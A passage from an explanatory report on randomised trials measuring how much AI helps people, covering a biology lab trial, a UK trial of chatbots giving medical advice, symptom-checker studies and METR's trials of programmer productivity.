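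Participants also vary in how well they use AI. An interviewee at an AI company said that a complete novice might show little benefit now but succeed at the same task after six months of learning the tools. A trial measures the model and its user together, so a trial with unskilled users can show little benefit even from a capable model. Researchers can test people's skill beforehand, train them, or randomise separately within skilled and unskilled groups so that each condition gets a similar mix. Hong and colleagues trained participants, but 40% of those given language models never uploaded an image, even though the models could interpret photographs of their work. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, though this may be because people who were struggling asked more questions.

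### What can go wrong while a trial runs

Paskov and colleagues classify unannounced changes to a model during a trial as a problem native to language models. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests under the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If a change reaches everyone in the treated group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a changing product rather than a single model. If it reaches some participants before others, people in the same group are no longer receiving the same treatment. Companies could prevent this by labelling each version clearly and giving researchers access to a fixed version for the length of a study. Hong and colleagues instead deliberately added new models as they came out. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the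 final week, so the trial provides little evidence about either.

Contamination is more likely than in a drug trial, because a control group can't usually obtain an experimental drug but can open a chatbot on their phones. People with access can also pass on what they have learned to people without it (spillover). The interviewees proposed blocking AI on the devices participants use, keeping the groups apart, monitoring use, and offering an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Where people inevitably talk to one another, as in a classroom, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising whole groups. This normally takes more participants, because members of a class tend to resemble each other.

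Contamination makes an effect look smaller. Suppose using AI raises anyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points. If 90% of the treated group use it, the group's success rate rises by 9 points. If 20% of the control group secretly use it too, their rate rises by 2 points. The measured difference will be 7 points, although the effect of use is still 10. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, the researchers would also need about twice as many people as they would to detect a 10-point difference.

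Removing participants who broke the rules, as some interviewees proposed, could reintroduce the bias that randomisation was meant to prevent, because those who cheat may be the most resourceful members of the control group or the ones doing worst. The guidelines recommend keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, which gives 7 points in the example, and then estimating the effect on people whose use depended on their assignment. Dividing 7 by the difference in use, 0.9 − 0.2, recovers the 10-point effect, provided that assignment affected success only by changing who used AI. A school deciding whether to pay for access needs the first estimate, because some pupils will ignore the AI and others would have used a chatbot anyway.

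In the biology trial, the two groups worked in separate spaces on restricted laptops. In a survey at the end, only four people in the control group said they had used AI for help, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Others may not have reported it, but if the answers are roughly accurate, such use was far too rare to hide a large benefit from AI.

Participants' expectations are harder to control. People given a chatbot may try harder because they expect to succeed, and people without one may feel cheated and give up. Blinding the assessors prevents favouritism in the marking but doesn't correct for these changes in effort. The guidelines recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features turned off, which at least rules out differences in layout. Expectations distort a measurement of how much a model's advice helps, but they are part of the effect when a study asks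 what happens if an employer gives staff a chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks of the biology trial, participants with language models came to think the models less helpful, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Results that age

Even a well-run trial measures only how particular people performed with particular models at the time. An interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that people confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they would do in a few years, once they had become much better at using it. Safety decisions often depend on this later performance, which a trial does not measure. Researchers also cannot simply repeat the trial on each new model, as they can with a fixed list of questions, because they would need to recruit new people every time.

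Medical studies of large language models can be well out of date by the time they are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in a study to the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Among the types of study that collected data, randomised trials were the furthest behind, with models an average of 2.81 generations old.

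The models tested in the biology trial are already out of date. Hong and colleagues suspected that beginners struggled partly because text conveys manual skill poorly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later analysed the participants' conversations. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice was part of the problem, the trial probably understates what a beginner could do with a current model, though only another trial could show by how much. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change if someone repeated the trial. Their median prediction for the language-model group was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

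The type of task also limits how far the result applies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses the trial alongside a study of eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The results are compatible because the study measured accuracy on a computer, while the trial measured whether people finished weeks of physical work. Quoting either as "the effect of AI on biological risk" would be misleading.

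The interviewees mainly recommend carefully reporting the model, users, comparison and date, so that readers can judge what still applies. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still reliable. The biology trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. Twice-yearly trials suit models whose safeguards a company can tighten after release, but they would be of little use for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

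### Strict tests or rich description

Researchers disagree about how much statistical evidence to demand from trials that are this difficult to run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for a stricter standard. Under its 33 guidelines, researchers should register their plan and a single primary outcome in advance, calculate the sample size they need using cautious assumptions, and report the size and uncertainty of each effect. The guidelines set the p-value threshold for new causal claims about AI at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, but allow a looser standard for direct replications and for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. They also recommend labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" instead of "significant" and "non-significant".

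The case for strictness is that the field is young, researchers have many choices about models, prompts and analysis, and early mistakes could shape policy for years. The guidelines cite evidence that only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when tested on new data, and that effects in repeat studies are typically less than half the size of the originals. By this standard, the higher success rate among regular attenders in the biology trial is only suggestive.

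A stricter threshold requires a larger sample or increases the risk of missing real effects. A trial with 72 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20% at the 0.05 threshold, but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a claim that AI improves productivity, since a false positive wastes money and a missed effect can wait for the next study. It is less attractive for a trial about weapons, where missing a real effect could be the worse mistake. The guidelines offer some protection by suggesting equivalence tests for claims of little or no effect. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and must then show that the true effect is probably smaller. If the researchers in the biology trial had set the limit at a doubling, the trial would not have passed, because its interval for the core tasks extended to 2.62.

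Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies like theirs. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, attempted a three-day biology task. The researchers randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. On the first attempt, three people with o1 finished, compared with one without it. A gap at least that large in o1's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and staff had helped participants who got stuck, so we can learn very little from the results about what people could do without staff help.

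In their view, people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for significance tests to be worth pursuing. They prefer detailed records of how each person works, with objective measurements at every stage, so that researchers can see where AI helps and where it fails. In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants later reported that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down. A table of success rates would not include either finding, and both could help developers improve the product or restrict its misuse.

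Random assignment exists to deal with variation between people, and the usual response to that variation is to recruit more participants, so it isn't much of an argument against hypothesis tests. Cost is a stronger objection. A team that can afford only ten participants, or even a hundred, may have little hope of detecting a change in a rare outcome. That team would do better to spend its money on close observation than on a test that will probably be inconclusive, although observation can't justify the claim that AI raised the success rate.

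The two positions also overlap. The guidelines recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain results, and Romero-Severson and colleagues still assigned people at random. A small observational pilot can also improve the trial that follows, especially by showing how hard the task is. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because there is little room for improvement if most of the control group succeed. Their own task turned out to be too easy. The biology trial's core tasks were too hard, and almost nobody in either group completed them. A larger pilot might have revealed this before 153 people spent eight weeks on them.

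### The word "uplift"

The name for these studies is also in dispute. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer, because AI access does not always improve performance, but keep it because people in AI policy already use it. RAND published a version of their work as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, without "uplift" in the title. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "AI evaluation RCT" because organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. RAND has applied it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference in performance between two versions of a model, which can be measured without human participants.

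Romero-Severson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nobody can measure uplift until they have specified who is trying to do what. Uplift might mean finishing a procedure at all for a lone amateur with poor equipment, or a higher yield for someone who needs a certain quantity of a substance. The same AI system could make a large difference by one of these measures and none by the other.

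*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many of the safety thresholds set by companies and governments refer to increasing human capabilities without stating whether the people in the comparison already have AI. A new model might help people much more than a search engine does but barely more than a chatbot released six months earlier. Whether it passed would then depend on which comparison the evaluator chose.

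## Why a capable model may not help its user: the medical advice trial

People can do badly with a model that does well by itself. Researchers measure model-alone performance by giving a task directly to the model, and joint performance by giving it to a person who can use the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured both on the same medical problems. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what might be wrong with a patient and where to seek help, and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

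### What the participants did

Three doctors wrote ten short case descriptions, or vignettes, and revised each one until they all agreed on how urgently the patient needed care. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. In the haemorrhage vignette, the participant plays a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Every vignette also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

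Participants answered two questions. For one, they chose which health service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. For the other, they named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that decision. To score the second question, the researchers asked four more doctors, who did not know the intended answers, which conditions they would consider, and combined their lists. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the combined list, and wrong guesses did not lower the score. Listing more conditions therefore gave participants more chances to score, but they listed only 1.33 on average.

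The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o because the public was most likely to use it, Meta's Llama 3 because developers can download it and build medical products on it, and Cohere's Command R+ because it searches the internet before replying. They did not tell participants which model they had. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the site of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Data collection ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024. Each person answered up to two vignettes, and the researchers stopped at 600 answers per group. Between 20 and 30 people dropped out of each group after the task began, so differences in dropout are unlikely to explain the results.

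### What an odds ratio of 1.76 means

The models had no detectable effect on where people sought help. Across all four groups, 43.0% of answers were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The control group was better at naming conditions than the users of each model. Bean and colleagues report that its odds of success were 1.76 times those of the three model groups combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If 34.5% of the model users' answers were correct, their odds would be 0.345 / 0.655, or 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives the control group odds of 0.93, or a success rate of 0.93 / 1.93, about 48%. The control group's actual rate is probably a little lower, since 34.5% is an upper limit for the model users.

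In this calculation, the control group's success rate is about 14 percentage points higher, which makes it 39% more likely to be right, not 76%. The interval is probably slightly too narrow, because the analysis treats the 600 answers in each group as independent although most people gave two, but correcting for this is unlikely to overturn a difference this large. The ratio was similar, at 1.57, for naming at least one of the more serious conditions, which the doctors had marked as "red flags".

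In their summary for general readers, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment". That claim is fair for naming conditions but too strong for choosing a health service, where the groups did about equally well. The trial also had no group that relied on judgement alone.

Users' opinions of the models were a poor guide to how well the models helped them. People who used GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions than the control group but were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

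### Where the benefit was lost

Because the researchers kept every conversation, they could check whether a correct suggestion ever reached the user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
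| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

GPT-4o identified a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when it answered on its own. Users' final answers included one less often still, by at least another 31 points. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average, so mentioning a condition to users was not enough to get them to name it.

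The models could have helped much less with the choice of service. Llama 3 alone was right 48.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the people using it. Even if everyone had followed its answers perfectly, they would have gained only a few percentage points. The trial is therefore strong evidence that people failed to benefit from the models' ability to identify medical conditions, but mediocre advice is part of the reason their choice of service did not improve.

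### What users left out

To explain the first 29 points of the drop, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one randomly chosen for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. One user with the gallstones vignette never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to gallstones. A doctor would have asked, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

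Conversations also went wrong for reasons other than missing information. In two, the model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, its reply focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency line, which would be of little help to someone in Britain.

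In the most alarming example, two people given the haemorrhage vignette sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue to a bleed, so the model was responding to a real difference between the messages, although Bean and colleagues present the replies as inconsistent. It still failed the first person, whose symptoms were worrying enough to justify asking how the headache had started.

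The 30 conversations show what can go wrong but are too few to show how often it does. If 16 of the 30 opening messages were incomplete, the share across all 1,800 conversations could be from about a third to 70%. Missing symptoms may also not explain all of the 29 points. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked directly for relevant conditions, whereas a user might ask only whether to see a doctor, or ask a narrow question such as whether stress could be the cause.

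### What users did with correct suggestions

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions, so users could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

Ignoring a correct suggestion is underreliance, as defined earlier. But these users had little basis for choosing, since the models gave them a short list that often had a wrong answer next to the right one. Two users appear to have been swayed by treating the model like a person, and one said that it "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld a symptom to test whether the model's suggestions would fit it. A few users handled mistakes well. For example, when Llama 3 misread the symptoms of kidney stones, one user steered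 the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

Interviews from Germany help explain how people weigh such advice. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues watched 24 people think aloud while using either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms. People who recognised the symptoms from their own experience often kept to their first opinion. Others dismissed replies that sounded generic or did not address what they had typed. When the advice contradicted what they believed, some chose more urgent care just to end the confusion. One participant was fairly sure that a problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

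Medical training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse either way than the AI alone. In another study they cite, doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and the model alone again did better than both groups. However, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes the results of early randomised trials of such help for doctors as divergent.

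These studies compare people using a model with people working alone and with the model working alone. A person using a model can do better than they would alone but worse than the model would alone, as happened with the doctors in the diagnosis study. Whether to give people access to a model depends mostly on the first comparison. The second indicates how much people's results might improve if they and the model worked together better. In the British trial, people using the models were no better at naming conditions than people without them, and worse than the models alone.

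### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers could save much of the cost of such trials if a cheaper test predicted the results. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests, which they added after registering the main study.

The first was MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected the 236 questions about the conditions in their vignettes and compared each model's score with its users' results. The models usually reached 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. In several cases, though, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users' answers on the matching vignette were correct. Across the ten vignettes, exam scores and users' results were largely unrelated.

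An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so it tests whether the model can connect them, which these models could mostly do already. It does not test whether the model can obtain facts that a user has left out, or whether the user will recognise the right answer. The comparison is rough, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, but a larger set of the same kind would not test these things either.

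Next, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o under instructions to have no medical knowledge. Each simulated patient read a vignette, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each combination of model and vignette ten times, making 300 conversations. The simulated patients did considerably better than the human participants, choosing the right service 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

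The simulated patients also did not match people on which vignettes were hard. If they predicted human results perfectly, people would score 10 points higher on vignettes where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher. When choosing a service, people scored between 2 and 3.3 points higher on those vignettes, depending on the model. When naming conditions, they scored about the same or slightly lower. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten vignettes per model, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

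The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one, while real people given the same vignette disagreed. Instructing GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge probably doesn't stop it from using what it knows when deciding which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe. The simulation reproduced part of the loss, since its 60.7% is well below the models' 94.9%. A developer could have used it to discover that conversation is harder than answering questions, but would have underestimated the difference.

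### How far the result carries

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* came out in February 2026, almost sixteen months after data collection ended, and developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests but doubt that this would necessarily help users. Their figures support that doubt for naming conditions. GPT-4o alone already scored 94.7%, so more medical knowledge could add only about five points. Any large improvement would have to come from asking better questions and explaining the answers more clearly. For choosing a service, the best model alone scored 64.7%, so better medical judgement could help a good deal.

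The participants were also acting. They were not in pain or frightened, and they were paid £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real headache. A real patient can answer a follow-up question that the vignette doesn't cover. But the participants had their symptoms written out in clear English, while real patients have to notice and describe their own. Stress might make real patients more careful or less careful. Both groups were acting, so it isn't obvious which way these differences bias the comparison between chatbots and other sources. The vignettes mostly covered familiar conditions, and a language model might have a greater advantage over a search engine for rare ones.

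The control condition affects the meaning of the result more than either of these. People who could search the web had good, free medical information, and NHS web pages are largely organised by condition, which may have helped them with the question about conditions. The trial shows that these models were no improvement on the web for British adults, not that they would be useless to someone with no reliable source of information. Researchers also could not easily repeat the comparison now, because ordinary searches often return AI-written answers, which few did in 2024.

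### Newer models

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the research team answers the objection about old models by arguing that studies of newer systems for triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) suggest the same problems remain. Newer models still make triage errors, but tests of a model alone can't show whether its users do any better.

*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care in 78% of assessments, and newer models were not better overall. In January 2026, another team tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which cites that test, the service recommended care that was not urgent enough for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent for 64.8% of cases that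 people could have managed at home.

Those figures are disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test kept the service from using outside sources such as web search, and that the way clinicians write vignettes can affect the score. The objection is reasonable, because consumers would normally have access to those sources. But the dispute is about how to test the system without users. Even if ChatGPT Health did excellently in a fairer test, it would only reach the level GPT-4o had already reached in 2024 at naming medical conditions.

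### Better interfaces

A chatbot that interviews the user should reduce the loss from symptoms the user doesn't mention. The best evidence comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which ran through the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. It randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot. One version, the only one whose model the paper names, was Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, and users led the conversation. The other four had to question the user before giving a final list of possible causes, using either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions the model chose.

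The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five causes included the diagnosis the participant had received from a health professional. Accuracy was 77.51% for the versions with standard questions and 72.07% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing versions had 27.57% higher accuracy than the one in which users led. Accuracy evidently falls when users decide what to mention, as they do with most consumer chatbots.

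These percentages come from a small part of the sample. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and clinicians assessed 517 of those cases. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, but the chatbot's advice could have affected who saw a doctor and who reported the result. More importantly, the study scored the model's list, not what people believed or did after reading it. The 34.5% in the British trial is the accuracy of the users' final answers, though Breda and colleagues describe it as a fall in the AI's accuracy. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. An interview might close much of the gap between that and 95%, but it would not help users who can't pick out the right suggestion.

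Other evidence that interviewing helps users is less direct. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people preferred a Google chatbot that asked for more context over the model it was built from, but the GPT-4o users showed that people can think well of a chatbot that hasn't helped them. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds. This is reassuring about supervised use with real patients, but the study had no comparison group.

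Kopka and colleagues measured decisions in a randomised trial of 600 people in Germany in March 2024. Participants read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after themselves. They then saw advice from ChatGPT or Ada and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so participants could not leave anything out. The accuracy of participants' choices rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

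The reason seems to be the advice itself. In cases suitable for self-care, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 36.9% among people with Ada and fell from 16.3% to 8.1% among people with ChatGPT. Most of those who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's reply chose more urgent care. ChatGPT's users did get more of the emergencies right, but there were too few emergencies to rule out chance. So people will improve their decisions if a system gives them specific advice that is usually correct. Participants saw only a results screen, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have entered their symptoms into Ada accurately.

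Ada is not typical of such apps. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom apps chose the right level of care between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time. Language models ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%, and people without help from 47.3% to 62.4%. The ranges for models and people overlap, so in some of these settings a user would gain little even by following the model's advice exactly.

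Newer designs have therefore probably narrowed the gap between what a model knows and what it suggests in conversation, but none of these studies shows that people who consult a current language model make better medical decisions than people who search the web. A much larger trial, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran between April and July 2025, could test this for models from that year. According to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people read one of 48 vignettes, gave an initial answer, used either the Chinese model DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine, and then answered again. The entry gives no results.

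Recording answers before and after will show whether the model changed anyone's mind, which the British trial could not. But the exclusion rules are a concern. The researchers planned to drop search engine users who finished in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finished in under six, which could remove more of the careless participants from the DeepSeek group. They also planned to drop people who answered "don't know", but such a trial should count it as a failure when someone consults a chatbot and still has no idea what is wrong.

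## Effects on work and learning

A programmer who starts using an AI assistant may finish more work, may believe that the assistant saves time, and may become better or worse at programming without it. These effects are easy to confuse, but measuring one reveals little about the others. In the medical trial, for instance, participants who used GPT-4o did worse than the control group but were more willing to recommend language models.

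Output during AI use, beliefs about AI's help, and skill each need a different study design. To measure output, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to AI or no AI, then compare the time taken or the quality of the work. To measure beliefs, they ask people how much AI helped, preferably the same people whose output they measured. To measure skill, they randomly assign some people to use AI during a period of work or study, then give both groups the same test without AI.

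### Programmers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, is the best-known study of both people's output and their beliefs about it. The researchers paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The study used the AI tools of February to June 2025.

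Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip determined whether the programmer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, the programmer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

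Fixing the list of jobs in advance stops AI from changing what counts as output. People using an AI assistant may write longer code or divide the same work into more pieces. These programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on jobs that allowed AI, so a study that counted lines would have recorded a large gain.

Across 246 jobs, allowing AI increased the time taken by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The programmers had expected such a job to take about 46 minutes, and after the study they believed it had taken 48. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting about 37 minutes.

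The programmers recorded how long each job took, which is easier than estimating how long it would have taken under the other condition. If their faith in AI had biased these self-reported times, it would probably have made the jobs with AI look shorter. The researchers also had screen recordings, and they found three cases of cheating in the 54 they checked.

One possible reason people were so wrong about AI's effect on their own work is that nobody did the same job twice, once with AI and once without, so they never saw the comparison they were asked about. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easily mistaken for taking less time. They judged jobs in general fairly well, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. In the recordings, people working with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and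 a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI often lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI's code was also unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. These explanations are tentative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

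They also limit how far the result applies. A beginner on a small new project has neither five years of knowledge to draw on nor a million lines of old code to avoid breaking. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimated that repeated trials could plausibly find anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase if the effects of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The trial is decent evidence that these programmers were slower with these tools, but weak evidence about programmers in general. Even if the slowdown doesn't generalise, the finding that people can badly misjudge the benefit still holds.

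### When people refuse the control condition

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 jobs from 143 projects. METR (2026) reported in February that jobs took 18% less time with AI among the returning programmers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was that some programmers and jobs had dropped out of the comparison.

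By then, many programmers used agents, AI tools that can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. More of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

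A hypothetical programmer has ten jobs that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes each and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the average time by a third. If the programmer keeps four of the five jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured reduction will be only 11%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing jobs were never assigned to either condition.

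Some programmers also didn't finish jobs they had submitted if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If people abandon the longest jobs, the remaining ones will make work without AI look faster than it is. Agents also made jobs harder to time, because a programmer who starts an agent and works on something else while it runs has no obvious way to say how long the first job took.

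METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true benefit, because programmers withheld the jobs on which they expected AI to help most. However, the earlier trial had shown that such expectations can be wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) partly checks these expectations against the trial's results. AI sped up the jobs in the trial by 6% overall, but by 12% on those that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. Their expectations therefore seem somewhat informative about where AI helps, although the withheld jobs might differ from the submitted ones.

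Selection probably affected the 2025 trial too, though less severely. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and also large, open-ended ones that were awkward to define. They also thought it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later.

### Other ways to estimate the benefit

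One solution is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (gives an existing model further training). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

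Under this design, everyone works with AI, and nobody can keep a task out of the study. But it compares two models, so it doesn't measure the difference between AI and no AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task, Fable 5 sped them up by more than 1.8 times compared with working without AI. The task also suits AI better than work that depends on unwritten knowledge of a large project, because a computer can score each attempt.

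Studies with fixed tasks can still include a group without AI if the tasks are short enough for people to tolerate doing them unaided. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small randomised study in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning and social science papers by rerunning their code. Working with an AI agent more than halved the time. Everyone with an agent finished, but in a fifth of the sessions without AI, people reached the three-hour limit first. The true difference is therefore probably larger, because work that would have taken longer was counted as three hours. The participants were running unfamiliar code, whereas the developers in METR's first trial worked on code they knew well.

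Surveys avoid the problem of refusal, but they measure what respondents believe. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on different tasks when some become quicker to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week. Measured by speed alone, this saves almost the whole week, but the researcher would not have built the display without AI, and it adds little to the project.

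Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It found public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The median respondent estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025. METR's first trial, which was under way then, found a slowdown, though it covered different people and measured time rather than value.

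Records of what people do with AI have a similar problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated savings from the transcripts of seven technical staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. Jobs done with the agent appeared to go 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people choose jobs that suit the agent and wouldn't have done all of them by hand.

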